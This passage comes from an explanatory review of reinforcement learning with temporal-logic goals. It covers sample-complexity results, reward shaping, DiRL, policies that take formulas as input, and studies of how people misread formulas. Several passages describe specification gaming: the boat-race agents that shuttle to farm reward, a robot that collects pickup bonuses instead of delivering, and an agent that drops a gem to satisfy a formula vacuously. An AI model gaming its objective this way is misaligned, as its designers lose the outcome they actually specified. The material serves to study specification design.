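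*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) uses the transient time B to describe how long a run takes to settle, meaning to enter a set of states that it will keep revisiting forever. B is the longest average time to settle, over all starting states and all policies that always choose the same action in the same state. The paper compares the number of samples needed for each state-action pair, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

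| Goal | Samples per state and action | What determines the number, besides ε |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward | 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) | The discount factor γ, which the designer chooses |
| Reach a state and stay there | B/ε² | The transient time B, which depends on the environment |
| Visit a set of states infinitely often | 1/p + B/ε² | B and a lower bound p on certain transition probabilities, which also depend on the environment |

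For each goal, some problems need about that many samples whatever the algorithm. Discounted reward also needs many more samples when the future matters more, since raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number by 1,000. But the designer knows γ, whereas in the two-button problem B is 1/x, and the learner isn't given that value.

Other researchers rely on related quantities. In 2024, Mateo Perez, Fabio Somenzi and Ashutosh Trivedi gave an algorithm for LTL goals whose guarantee depends on a mixing time T, roughly how long a run takes to show its long-term behaviour. According to Wagner and colleagues, the algorithm needs about |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴ samples in total, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. In the same year, Jakub Svoboda, Suguman Bansal and Krishnendu Chatterjee used the expected conditional distance, roughly the average number of steps to the target on runs that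 reach it.

The last of these times is probably the easiest to estimate, because a manager who has watched people deliver coffee knows roughly how long a successful delivery takes. B is harder to estimate because it covers foolish policies that nobody has tried. An engineer would need records of long runs to estimate T. An estimate that is too high only makes training longer, but the guarantee no longer holds if an estimate is too low.

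### Optimal from some stage on

Palasamudram and colleagues drop the fixed number of samples and have their algorithm guess the missing information. It learns to reach a target state, and the product construction extends it to other LTL goals. In each stage k, the algorithm sets ε, δ and its guess for the smallest transition probability all to 1/2ᵏ. It then simulates many runs, counts the transitions, calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability of reaching the target, and outputs a policy.

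If the true smallest probability is one in a million, the guess is too high until stage 20, when it falls to 1/1,048,576. From then on, with enough simulated runs, each stage's policy is within 1/2ᵏ of the best with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ. Only finitely many policies assign one fixed action to each state, so there is a gap between the best value and the next best. Once 1/2ᵏ is smaller than this gap, any such policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best must be optimal. The failure probabilities of the later stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

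The exact claim is that, with probability 1, the algorithm reaches a stage after which every policy it outputs is optimal. This is stronger than the earlier result by Le and colleagues, which shows only that the value approaches the optimum. But a user can't tell when the algorithm has reached that stage.

Palasamudram and colleagues do prove a lower limit for the gap:

(2D)^(−2|A||S|) × 2^(−2|S|)

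where D is the largest common denominator of the probabilities for any one action. The lift and the door from the discounting example have four states, two actions and D = 20. The formula gives about 10⁻²⁸, while the actual gap between the lift and the door is 0.5. Waiting until ε falls below 10⁻²⁸ would take 94 stages.

The number of runs in each stage is another obstacle, because the proof allows for cases where a run's probability of including the rarest transition is only (μpₖ/|A|)^|S|, where pₖ is the current guess and μ is the share of random actions. In the same small example, with μ = 0.5, this probability is one in 268 million at stage 5. The program the researchers tested makes practical adjustments to the theory.

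They ran it ten times on each of nine standard verification problems. The success rate of the learned policies typically settled by stage 2. In one problem, about philosophers who share forks, the policy was already optimal at stage 2, but the upper and lower bounds only began to converge around stage 16, so a user who didn't know the right answer would have had to wait for the bounds. In another problem, the highest possible probability of success is 0, so every policy is optimal and the test shows little. The results are encouraging about how soon good policies appear, but users still need a stopping rule.

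### Patrols with a condition attached

Wagner and colleagues study robots that must visit one set of states infinitely often with the highest possible probability, while also visiting another set infinitely often with a probability of at least q. For example, a manager could ask for the most reliable patrol of the lab among those that keep returning to the charger on at least 95% of runs.

A condition of this kind changes what the best policy looks like. Suppose the robot can stay in the lobby or take the old lift, which jams half the time, and the manager accepts a jam on 10% of runs. The best plan is to take the lift on 20% of runs. A policy that depends only on the current state can't do this, because with any fixed nonzero chance of taking the lift at each step, the robot will eventually take it on every run. The robot has to decide at random at the start and keep to its decision. Wagner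 and colleagues prove that choosing between two policies in this way is always enough, though each policy may need random choices of its own or one bit recording which set the robot visited last.

The algorithm first uses the samples to find regions where a robot could stay forever, then treats each region as a single state. This reduces the patrol to a problem of reaching the right region. With about 1/p + B/ε² samples per state and action, the learned policy is probably within ε of both the required probability q and the best achievable result. The bound p needs to cover only the probabilities of transitions inside those regions.

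B alone isn't enough. Suppose a robot has to visit an office infinitely often. It can take a corridor that leads to a permanently open office half the time and to a dead end otherwise. Or it can enter an annexe, where it visits an office once and then waits at a door that lets it back in with probability β at each attempt. If β is 0, the annexe always fails, so the corridor is better, with a 50% chance of success. If β is one in a million, the annexe succeeds with probability 1. B is small in both cases because every run settles within a few steps, but the robot needs about a million attempts at the door to tell the two cases apart.

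The algorithm assumes a simulator that can sample from any state on request, whereas a physical robot first has to reach that state. Perez and colleagues' guarantee covers learning from ordinary runs but requires many more samples. Wagner and colleagues also leave general LTL goals with such limits to future work.

If B and p are unknown, they too offer a guarantee in the limit. With N samples per state and action, the algorithm assumes a transient time of B = N^¼ and aims for an accuracy of ε = N^(−¼), which are 10 and 0.1 at 10,000 samples. With probability 1, both the shortfall from q and the distance from the best result shrink to zero. But if the true transient time were a million, the assumption would become valid only after 10²⁴ samples.

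### Do real tasks have deadlines?

An engineer might object that the impossibility result concerns robots with unlimited time, whereas real tasks have deadlines. With a deadline, every LTL goal becomes finitary and PAC-learnable. Yang and colleagues list this as one way forward. Writing "for 100 steps" in plain LTL takes a formula with 100 parts, so researchers have designed languages that express time limits more compactly.

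This reply is convincing for a delivery. If the manager needs her coffee within 1,000 steps and x is one in a million, even the right button succeeds on only 0.1% of runs. Choosing the wrong one lowers her chance of getting coffee by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the learner can safely ignore the difference. But the deadline has to be one she actually wants, because a shorter one chosen to make learning easier can turn the unreliable lift into the correct answer.

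The reply is weaker for a rule such as never breaking a plant, which applies for as long as the robot is in use. A guarantee for each 50-step delivery doesn't provide an equally strong guarantee for a year of deliveries. If the best policy breaks no plants and the learned policy is within 0.01 of it, the robot may break a plant on 1% of deliveries, and would then have a 63% chance of breaking at least one in 100 deliveries.

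The manager could instead set the deadline at a year. At one step a second for eight hours a day, 250 days make 7.2 million steps. The number of samples that Yang and colleagues prove sufficient for a finitary formula grows at least as fast as the cube of the deadline, so going from 50 steps to a year multiplies it by at least about 3 × 10¹⁵. A better algorithm might need far fewer samples, but the learner would still have to discover dangers that are rare on any one day but likely over a year. For rules of this kind, a list of everything that can go wrong is more useful than a longer training run. Engineers also need such a list to build an absolute shield.

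## Do logical goals speed up learning and carry over to new tasks?

Even without a guarantee, the manager may prefer a formula to a hand-written reward if the robot learns faster from it, or if she can later give the robot a different formula without retraining. Researchers claim both advantages and have tested them in simulation.

### Why a reward for success alone is slow

A formula gives every failed run a score of 0, so until a robot first succeeds, its scores don't show which failures came closest. Jothimurugan and colleagues note that this problem gets worse as specifications become more complex. Suppose a robot moving at random has a 10% chance of completing each stage of an errand. It earns its first reward after about 10 runs on a one-stage errand, but after about 100,000 on a five-stage one. The automaton's state records how far the robot has got, but doesn't change these odds.

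CRM's imagined experiences help with the later stages, but in a large continuous space a robot may rarely reach any of the relevant places by chance.

### Rewards for progress through the automaton

A common remedy is to reward the robot for completing each stage. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) describes methods that count the transitions between the current automaton state and an accepting one, and reward actions that lower the count. In the coffee task, the count is two before the robot picks up the coffee, one while it carries the coffee and zero after delivery.

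A poorly chosen bonus can lead the robot to collect bonuses instead of completing the task. Suppose each pickup earns 0.5, a spill returns the automaton to "no coffee", and the robot can spill and refill every four steps. With γ = 0.9, repeating this forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9⁴), or about 1.45, counted from the first pickup. Picking up one cup and delivering it five steps later is worth only 0.5 + 0.9⁵, or about 1.09, so the robot never delivers the coffee.

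Designers can avoid this by giving each automaton state u a number Φ(u), called its potential, and adding γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward for each step. Let Φ be 0.5 for "carrying" and 0 for the other states. A pickup then earns 0.45, each further step with the coffee costs 0.05, and a spill costs 0.5. Over a run of T steps, the discounted additions cancel except at the two ends:

Σ γᵗ · (γΦ(uₜ₊₁) − Φ(uₜ)) = γᵀΦ(u_T) − Φ(u₀)

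Both remaining terms are 0 if the run starts without coffee and ends in "delivered" or "failed". In a run that never ends, the first term shrinks to 0. The additions give feedback earlier without changing which policy is best.

The robot still gets no guidance within a stage, so it has to find the coffee machine by chance. Counting transitions also does not distinguish an easy stage from an impossible one.

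An automaton state also may not show how the robot made progress. For F(coffee ∨ tea), the automaton enters the same state whichever drink the robot finds. Brindise and colleagues instead label every part of a formula as true, false or open, with "open" meaning that their algorithm can't yet settle it. In their example, an agent must collect two keys, written as F keyA ∧ F keyB. Once it has key A, F keyA is true, while F keyB and the whole formula remain open. Merging repeated labels gives each run a short signature. A learner could compare signatures to find ways of doing the task that it hasn't tried. They offer this as a theoretical basis for later work, without extensive experiments, so it is unknown whether it speeds up learning.

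### Scoring near misses

The robustness score of signal temporal logic can guide learning within a stage. Each basic condition is an inequality f(s) > 0 with score f(s), and the scores of compound formulas are computed from these values.

| Formula | Score at step t |
|---|---|
| f(s) > 0 | f(sₜ) |
| ¬φ | The score of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∧ ψ | The lower of the two scores |
| φ ∨ ψ | The higher of the two scores |
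| F φ, within a time interval | The highest score of φ in the interval |
| G φ, within a time interval | The lowest score of φ in the interval |
| φ U ψ, within a time interval | The highest value, over steps j in the interval, of the lower of ψ's score at j and φ's lowest score before j |

A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative one means that it doesn't. Suppose the robot must come within 1 metre of the office and always stay more than 0.5 metres from the plants. A run whose closest distance to the office is 4 metres scores 1 − 4 = −3 on the first condition, and one whose closest distance is 2 metres scores 1 − 2 = −1. If each run's closest distance to a plant is 0.8 metres, both score 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on the second condition. A run's overall score is the lower of its two scores, so the first run gets −3 and the second gets −1. The second run therefore counts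 as better, even though neither satisfies the formula.

But a policy with a higher average score may satisfy the formula less often. Suppose one policy always scores 0.1 and never fails, while another scores 1 on 80% of runs but fails on the rest, scoring −0.5. The second averages 0.7, so a learner that maximises the average picks it. The scale of each condition matters as well, because taking the lower of two scores might mean comparing metres with degrees. Distance can also be a poor measure of progress, since the robot may be 2 metres from the office but on the wrong side of a wall.

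### Planning over subtasks with DiRL

In the main example of *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a grid of nine rooms. It must visit either the top-left or the bottom-right corner, then reach the top-right corner, without touching an obstacle. The obstacle makes the top left harder to reach, but walls block the direct path from the bottom right to the top right. A learner rewarded for reaching either intermediate corner is likely to settle on the bottom right and get stuck.

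Their algorithm, DiRL, learns subtasks and plans over them at the same time. The user writes the task in SPECTRL, a language with four constructions:

φ ::= achieve b | φ₁ ensuring b | φ₁ ; φ₂ | φ₁ or φ₂

Here b is a condition on a single state. "Achieve b" means reaching a state where b is true, and "ensuring b" means keeping b true throughout. The semicolon puts one task after another, and "or" offers a choice. The coffee task becomes

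(achieve coffee ; achieve office) ensuring clear

where "clear" is true whenever the robot is not on a plant. SPECTRL can't express an endless patrol. It also has no "and" between tasks, so fetching coffee and mail in either order becomes (coffee ; mail) or (mail ; coffee).

A program translates the formula into an abstract graph. Each vertex is a region of the state space, and each edge is the subtask of getting from one region to another while obeying the safety condition. A run satisfies the formula exactly when it follows some path from the initial vertex to a final one. The graph has no cycles and at most one more vertex than the formula has operators. It therefore avoids the exponential growth of LTL automata, but the formula language is less expressive than LTL.

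The graph comes from the formula alone, so it contains no information about walls. DiRL has to learn a policy for an edge e and run it to estimate P(e), the probability that it succeeds. The cost of the edge is

c(e) = −log P(e)

Adding these weights along a path corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight is the one most likely to succeed. DiRL looks for it with a version of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, which always continues from the unprocessed vertex with the lowest total weight so far.

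Suppose the agent learns to reach the bottom right on 95% of runs (cost 0.05) and the top left on 80% (cost 0.22). DiRL first trains a policy for the next edge from the bottom right, but the policy succeeds on only 5% of runs, for a total cost of 3.05. The top left is now the unprocessed vertex with the lowest cost. From there the agent learns to reach the goal on 90% of runs, for a total cost of 0.33. No unprocessed vertex has a lower cost, so DiRL returns this path, with an estimated success rate of 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. If the agent had reached the bottom right on only 60% of runs, at a cost of 0.51, DiRL would have finished without training a policy from there.

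The order also determines where each policy starts training. If the agent always enters the top-left room by the same door, the next policy should be trained from that door. DiRL therefore trains each edge from the states where the earlier policies arrive. In the experiments, each edge used a robustness-style reward made up of the score for the target region plus a penalty whenever the agent violated the safety condition.

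### What DiRL gains and gives up

Jothimurugan and colleagues compared DiRL with Q-learning for reward machines, its hierarchical variant, versions of both with counterfactual experience, and three other methods. In a world of 16 rooms, the tasks ranged from reaching either of two corners to completing a chain of four segments, each with a similar choice of corners. With all doors open, DiRL learned good policies for every task, while none of the other methods got beyond one segment. The number of training steps DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the graph. DiRL also did best when a simulated robot arm had to approach a block, grip it, lift it and carry it to a target.

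These results show that planning over subtasks helps with long tasks. They don't show that a formula is better than a reward, because the reward machines also described the stages of each task. The comparison also slightly favors DiRL, which assumes that the simulator can restart from any state the agent has already visited. Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest that an agent without this ability could use its earlier policies to reach the starting point of the next subtask, but that takes extra steps. *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) keeps the abstract graph and explicitly aims to use fewer environment steps.

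DiRL doesn't guarantee an optimal policy. It guarantees only that the chosen path succeeds with at least the probability implied by its cost, which is 72% in the example. Because it commits to one path, it can't adapt to where the agent arrives. Suppose a lift leaves the robot at the north or south end of a lobby with equal probability. Only corridor A leads to the office from the north end, and only corridor B leads there from the south end. Either fixed path succeeds half the time, while a robot that chose the corridor after leaving the lift would always succeed. Each edge policy is also trained only to reach its own region, even if another spot in that region would make the next subtask easier.

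### Policies that take a formula as input

DiRL learns policies for one task, while the Logical Options Framework, which Brandon Araki and colleagues presented in 2021, lets an agent reuse its policies on new tasks. The agent learns one short policy for each subgoal and plans over the task's automaton, so for a new formula with the same subgoals it mainly has to make a new plan.

Other researchers train a single policy that receives the task as part of its input. They give it a randomly drawn task in each training episode, hoping it will learn to carry out tasks it has never seen.

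Pashootan Vaezipoor and colleagues introduced LTL2Action in 2021. It uses formula progression, the same step-by-step rewriting that produced the coffee automaton earlier, but it rewrites the formula while the robot moves, so it doesn't need an automaton. A graph neural network converts the remaining formula's tree of operators into numbers for the policy.

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that this policy has to learn from experience what the temporal operators mean. The policy also can't learn endless tasks such as patrolling, because the formula never progresses to "true" and so never produces a positive reward.

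DeepLTL, by Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate (2025), builds a Büchi automaton for the new formula and searches it for paths that lead to an accepting cycle. Each path becomes a sequence of steps, each listing the labels the robot should produce and those it should avoid. The policy receives this sequence instead of the formula, so it doesn't have to learn what "until" means.

Jackermeier and colleagues' newer method, StructLTL, replaces the lists with short Boolean formulas. With the propositions a, b, c and d, the four labels {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d} become the single formula a ∧ ¬c. The policy can then combine what it has learned about a and about c. The policy also takes later steps into account when choosing how to carry out the current one. If the automaton has several paths, the program picks the one with the highest learned estimate of success from the robot's current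 state.

StructLTL trained on random sequences of at most two steps, with a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for producing a forbidden label. DeepLTL used the same curriculum, and LTL2Action used an adapted version. The tests used two simulated environments. In one, an agent moves between coloured zones, and all the green zones disappear once it enters a purple one. In the other, it moves crates and vases around a warehouse. One warehouse task was to pick up a crate and put it down in region B without putting it down on the way. The next table shows the reported success rates, averaged over 18 tasks that end. It includes GenZ-LTL, a method from another group in which the policy receives only the current subgoal.

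| Method | Zones, five ordinary tasks | Zones, three tasks that need foresight | Warehouse, ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% | 33% | 41% |
| DeepLTL | 92% | 85% | 77% |
| GenZ-LTL | 96% | 55% | 75% (simplified version) |
| StructLTL | 96% | 93% | 93% |

In a separate warehouse test, the agents trained on conditions that joined at most two propositions and then faced conditions that joined three. StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 97% of runs, depending on the task, and DeepLTL in 4% to 78%. Jackermeier and colleagues also tested chains of up to 12 subgoals. StructLTL did better than the other methods, although success fell as the chains grew longer.

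### Where generalisation fails

*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compared five such methods in 19 variants of three environments: a grid of letters, a floor with coloured zones, and a robot arm among coloured regions. The variants include wheeled and four-legged robots, camera images, moving zones and multiple agents. Each method trained for 15 million steps and was then tested on formulas like those in training and on unfamiliar ones, which were mostly longer and more deeply nested. GCRL-LTL chooses subgoals with a graph search, and RAD-embeddings gives the policy a learned summary of the automaton.

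| Method | Letters: familiar → unfamiliar | Zones: familiar → unfamiliar | Arm: familiar → unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% → 1% | 58% → 4% | 37% → 0% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% → 66% | 85% → 63% | 90% → 82% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91% → 79% | 92% → 69% | 96% → 75% |
| DeepLTL | 83% → 70% | 84% → 71% | 98% → 95% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% → 94% | 98% → 96% | 100% → 100% |

LTL2Action's collapse suggests that its network learned the shapes of the training formulas more than the meaning of the operators. Success rates for the other methods mostly fell by 3 to 23 percentage points. They also fell when the researchers added subgoals or increased the number of letters to avoid, and when they used more complex robots, camera images or moving zones.

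Safety violations were more common in endless tasks. When the agent had to keep returning to five letters and never touch six others, GCRL-LTL touched a forbidden letter on 56% of runs, DeepLTL on 37% and GenZ-LTL on 3%. Guo and colleagues attribute GenZ-LTL's low rate to its explicit treatment of safety constraints. In tasks for several agents, which none of the methods was designed for, even GenZ-LTL succeeded on only 69% to 80% of runs.

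Guo's group developed GenZ-LTL, and Jackermeier's developed DeepLTL and StructLTL. Each group's newest method did best in its own tests, but both groups ran their rivals' programs themselves, so LTL2Action's low scores, for instance, may partly reflect the training budget or settings. The differences between the two studies are more informative than these rankings. GenZ-LTL was nearly perfect in SpecRLBench, where one subgoal rarely interferes with another, but succeeded only about half the time when entering a purple zone removed the green ones.

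The manager can therefore often give a trained robot a new combination of familiar places and restrictions without further training, but she can't assume that it will follow them. DeepLTL broke a safety condition in 13% of runs on unfamiliar zone formulas, so she would still want a shield to protect the plants. She also can't introduce a new proposition. If training never included a tea kitchen, the policy hasn't learned how to act on a formula that mentions one. Guo and colleagues list adapting to new propositions as an open problem.

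### When the next subgoal is enough

A goal-conditioned policy takes a target, such as a location, as input and tries to reach it. GenZ-LTL's policy is similar, but its input also includes what to avoid. The automaton keeps track of the task and supplies the next subgoal, so the policy never needs the whole formula. On the five ordinary zone tasks in Jackermeier and colleagues' tests, GenZ-LTL succeeded as often as StructLTL and took fewer steps. However, its average success fell to 91% without the hand-designed simplification of the robot's observations that it relied on.

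For the coffee errand in a building with one machine, such a policy would do as well as one that takes formulas as input. A few lines of ordinary code could send the robot to the machine and then to the office, and mark the plants as places to avoid. Temporal logic is more useful when an errand branches, when the restrictions change from one stage to the next, or when the robot has to keep repeating several patrol duties. Even then, the policy itself may need only the next subgoal as input.

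A policy needs more than its current subgoal when the way it reaches that subgoal affects the next one. In the earlier building with two coffee machines, a policy given only the subgoal of fetching coffee goes to the nearer machine, which makes the whole errand longer. A policy that also receives the next subgoal can learn to use the other machine.

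## Does a formula say what people mean?

A policy that satisfies a formula perfectly is useful only if the formula describes what its author wants. The same is true of rewards. Alechina and Logan recommend declarative specifications partly because they expect such specifications to reduce reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a loophole to earn more reward than the designer intended. Their example is the boat race that *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) adapted from the video game CoastRunners.

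### The boat race

The boat sails on a ring of eight cells around a wall. The corners are empty, and each of the four cells between them has an arrow pointing clockwise. The boat loses 1 point for every step and gains 3 for entering an arrow cell in the direction of its arrow. Leike and colleagues wanted the boat to sail laps as fast as possible. They trained two standard deep reinforcement learning agents for a million steps each, and both learned to move back and forth on the track instead of racing.

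A boat that starts in a corner and sails clockwise gets +2 for the first arrow tile, −1 for the next corner, +2 for the next tile, and so on. A boat that shuttles between the corner and the first tile gets exactly the same sequence. Both have 50 points after 100 steps, which is the maximum, so the reward function does not favor racing over shuttling, whatever the discount factor. Shuttling is probably easier to learn because it involves only two cells.

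A better reward would also solve the problem. If the boat lost 3 points whenever it left an arrow tile backwards, it would lose a net 2 points every two steps by shuttling. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes agents trained on a score that rises with each clockwise move and falls with each anticlockwise one. These agents behaved well, but an agent trained only on the original reward found the exploit.

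Alechina and Logan propose a formula instead. It names each tile after its arrow, so the clockwise order is up, right, down, left. Their rule for "up", described earlier, is one of four that they join with "and". For each tile a and the next tile b in clockwise order, the rule is

G(a → X(¬a U b))

Moving back and forth over the "right" tile violates the rule for that tile, because the boat touches "right" again before it reaches "down". But the boat can still satisfy the formula without racing. Each rule applies only after the boat has touched a particular tile, so a boat that pushes against the wall in its starting corner forever satisfies all four rules.

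A boat that sails the wrong way round, touching "up", "left", "down" and "right" in that order, also satisfies the formula. The rule for "up" requires the boat to reach "right" before it returns to "up", which it does after passing "left" and "down". The other rules hold for the same reason, since each forbids an early return to one tile but allows visits to the other two.

These results are for infinite runs, which is how Alechina and Logan define LTL. Training episodes are finite, and the formula is worse on finite runs because it requires the boat to touch another tile after the last one it touches, which is impossible. Only finite runs that touch no tile satisfy the formula, so an agent rewarded for satisfying it in 100-step episodes should learn to stay in its corner.

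The corrected version needs two weaker operators. N is the weak "next", which is true at the last position. φ W ψ, or "weak until", is like φ U ψ but is also true if ψ never happens and φ holds to the end. With "tile" for "on any arrow tile", the new formula is

G(up → N(¬tile W right)) ∧

G(right → N(¬tile W down)) ∧

G(down → N(¬tile W left)) ∧

G(left → N(¬tile W up)) ∧

F(right ∧ F(down ∧ F(left ∧ F up)))

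The first four lines now fix which tile comes next, and the last line requires the boat to visit all four in order.

| Run | Original formula, endless run | Original formula, 100 steps | Corrected formula, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise laps | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied |
| Shuttling over one tile | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Staying in the corner | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |
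| Anticlockwise laps | Satisfied | Violated | Violated |

Even the corrected formula allows one slow lap followed by a long rest. A designer who wants speed still has to add a deadline or a reward for finishing sooner.

### Rules that never apply

The parked boat satisfies the original formula vacuously, which means that the conditions in its "if … then" rules never come true. Another of Alechina and Logan's examples, for an agent in Minecraft, is "if it is night, stay in the shed":

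G(is_night → at_shed)

If every training episode ends before dark, every run satisfies this formula and the agent learns nothing about going to the shed. If 950 of 1,000 test runs end before dark and the agent stays outside in the other 50, it satisfies the formula on 95% of runs but breaks the rule every time it applies. A tester can detect this by counting the runs in which night falls and reporting their success rate separately.

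An agent given only a restriction may do nothing, so it also needs a goal. In a gridworld where an agent must cross an island without touching water, Adalat and Belardinelli assign 100 points to never being in the water, 50 to reaching the goal and −1 to each step. Standing still satisfies the first condition, so only the other two give the agent a reason to move. The designer must also choose the three numbers.

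A formula can miss its purpose even when its condition does apply. In another Minecraft task, the agent should take each full bag of gems to the shed and swap it for an empty one. Alechina and Logan express this with the condition

bag_full → F(at_shed ∧ ¬bag_full)

The formula has no condition about delivery, so an agent that can drop things can throw away one gem on the path and walk into the shed with a bag that is no longer full.

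### How well people read and write formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied such mistakes in *Little Tricky Logic*. Two of them had attended a talk in which a roboticist made an error while introducing LTL, and the audience didn't notice. They first had 90 students write and answer questions, which revealed likely misunderstandings. They then tested three more groups on translating between formulas and English in both directions, and on deciding whether a trace satisfies a formula.

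| Group | Wrong when translating LTL into English | Wrong when translating English into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students in a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met LTL before | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common error in writing formulas was to leave out an "always". Someone who wants the robot to stop for good after breaking a plant needs G(plant → G stopped). Without the second G, the robot may drive on one step later. Another error concerned events that should happen exactly once. For a single visit to the office, F(office ∧ X G ¬office) is not enough, because it requires only that there is a last visit and allows any number before it.

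About half of the 57 students confused "until" with "weak until", thinking φ U ψ could be true even if ψ never happened. A reader with this misconception would think the original boat formula works in a 100-step episode.

These error rates probably overstate the difficulty of ordinary formulas, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had exposed misunderstandings in the first round. Some wrong answers were also reasonable readings of ambiguous English. "Blue will turn on", for example, can mean that the blue light is on at some point or that it changes from off to on.

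In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) set a harder task that is closer to approving a real system. Their 62 participants, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team in signal temporal logic. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plan could meet it and still lose, or no plan could meet it. Each participant judged 30 cases, with the specification shown as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree.

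Participants averaged 45% correct, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants did well on valid specifications but usually approved those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they find one winning plan. A reader of the boat formula could likewise imagine a boat that races, see that it satisfies the formula, and never consider the parked boat.

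People familiar with formal methods scored higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Translating the symbols into English didn't significantly improve accuracy, so the notation alone doesn't explain the errors. The participants were new to the game and had only brief training, and Siu and colleagues don't claim that their figures predict performance in real work. But they also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described formal specifications as interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

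Later studies found similar difficulties. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve people's checking of formulas with active learning, a standard teaching method, but the task remained difficult. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, including De Giacomo, who helped to define LTLf, extended the surveys to LTLf and again found mistakes among experts. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutoring program that the group built from its catalogue of errors.

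### Letting a language model write the formula

If people write formulas badly, a language model could translate their English into formulas. Such translation is becoming more important because temporal logic is now the dominant specification language for verifying agents built on language models, according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026).

*Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026) prints the formulas that two models wrote for one scenario, in which a vehicle has to visit three goals and avoid three obstacles and a school. In both, each temporal operator covers the interval from 0 to 60. With the intervals left out, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote

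G ¬(o1 ∨ o2 ∨ o3 ∨ school) ∧ G(vx² ≤ 1) ∧ F g1 ∧ F g2 ∧ F g3 ∧ F start

and Llama 4 wrote

G ¬(o1 ∨ o2 ∨ o3 ∨ school) ∧ F(g1 ∧ F(g2 ∧ F g3)) ∧ F(x = 9 ∧ y = 1)

The formulas have different meanings, so at most one can match the instruction exactly. Claude's formula allows any order of goals and limits speed only from east to west and back. Llama's requires g1, g2 and g3 in that order and has no speed limit. Each of its nested intervals begins when the vehicle reaches the previous goal, so the vehicle may reach the third goal as late as time 180. If the vehicle begins in the region called "start", F start is already true at time 0, so Claude's formula never requires it to come back.

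A program can detect such differences by checking whether a translation is equivalent to a reference formula. Greenman and colleagues marked many of their students' answers this way. Comparing the text of the formulas isn't enough, because G ¬plant and ¬F plant mean the same thing. But a person first has to write a correct reference formula, and the researchers in Greenman's survey got 28% of such translations wrong.

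Both models have more capable successors, and one scenario isn't enough to show how often any model makes mistakes. Better models should make fewer technical errors, such as the nested intervals, but they can't determine what the user left unspecified. If an instruction only lists three goals, a translator has to ask whether their order matters.

### Refining a formula that is too coarse

Sometimes a formula has the right meaning but gives a learner too little guidance. For example, the target region "office" might include a locked storeroom that the robot can enter but not leave. Entering the storeroom counts as reaching the office, but the robot then can't go on to the next stage. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) introduces AutoSpec, which looks for such problems and changes the formula automatically.

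AutoSpec works with SPECTRL formulas and their abstract graphs, whose edges are subtasks. An algorithm such as DiRL first learns a policy for each edge. If a policy succeeds less often than the user requires, AutoSpec collects sample runs, tries four procedures in order and keeps the first one that raises the success rate enough. It then trains the policies for the updated graph. Ambadkar and colleagues tested each procedure on a problem designed for it.

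| Procedure | Change to the graph | Test problem | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqRefine | Shrinks the target to the part that successful runs reached, or adds places where runs failed to the area to avoid | A target that includes a trap; a dangerous short cut | 15% → 85%; 30% → 75% |
| AddRefine | Adds a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs | A long route through several rooms | 20% → 90% |
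| PastRefine | Keeps only the side of the starting region from which runs succeeded | Some starting points with no way to the goal | 40% → 80% |
| OrRefine | Adds a detour through another region in the graph | A blocked direct path | From 0% to success by the detour |

In a world of 100 rooms with several alternative routes, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from near 0 to about 60%. With randomly generated walls and target regions, the success rate rose from about 20% to 60%, and the average computing time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec also helped a simulated robot arm get around an invisible wall.

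AutoSpec failed when Ambadkar and colleagues combined it with an algorithm that spreads its training over all edges at once. That algorithm never completed the later edges, and AutoSpec needs successful runs to identify a better region.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that all four procedures are sound. If φ is the original formula and φᵣ the refined one, then for every run ζ

ζ ⊨ φᵣ implies ζ ⊨ φ

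AutoSpec can therefore remove runs from the set that satisfies the formula but can't add any. This prevents it from making the task easier by loosening the user's goal, but doesn't show that the original goal was right.

Suppose the manager writes "achieve coffee; achieve office" and forgets the plants. A run that crushes a plant counts as a success, so the formula gives AutoSpec no basis for excluding it. If the most reliable route goes over the plants, AutoSpec might even shrink the target to the side of the office where that route arrives. The robot would then crush plants more often, even though the refined formula would be sound.

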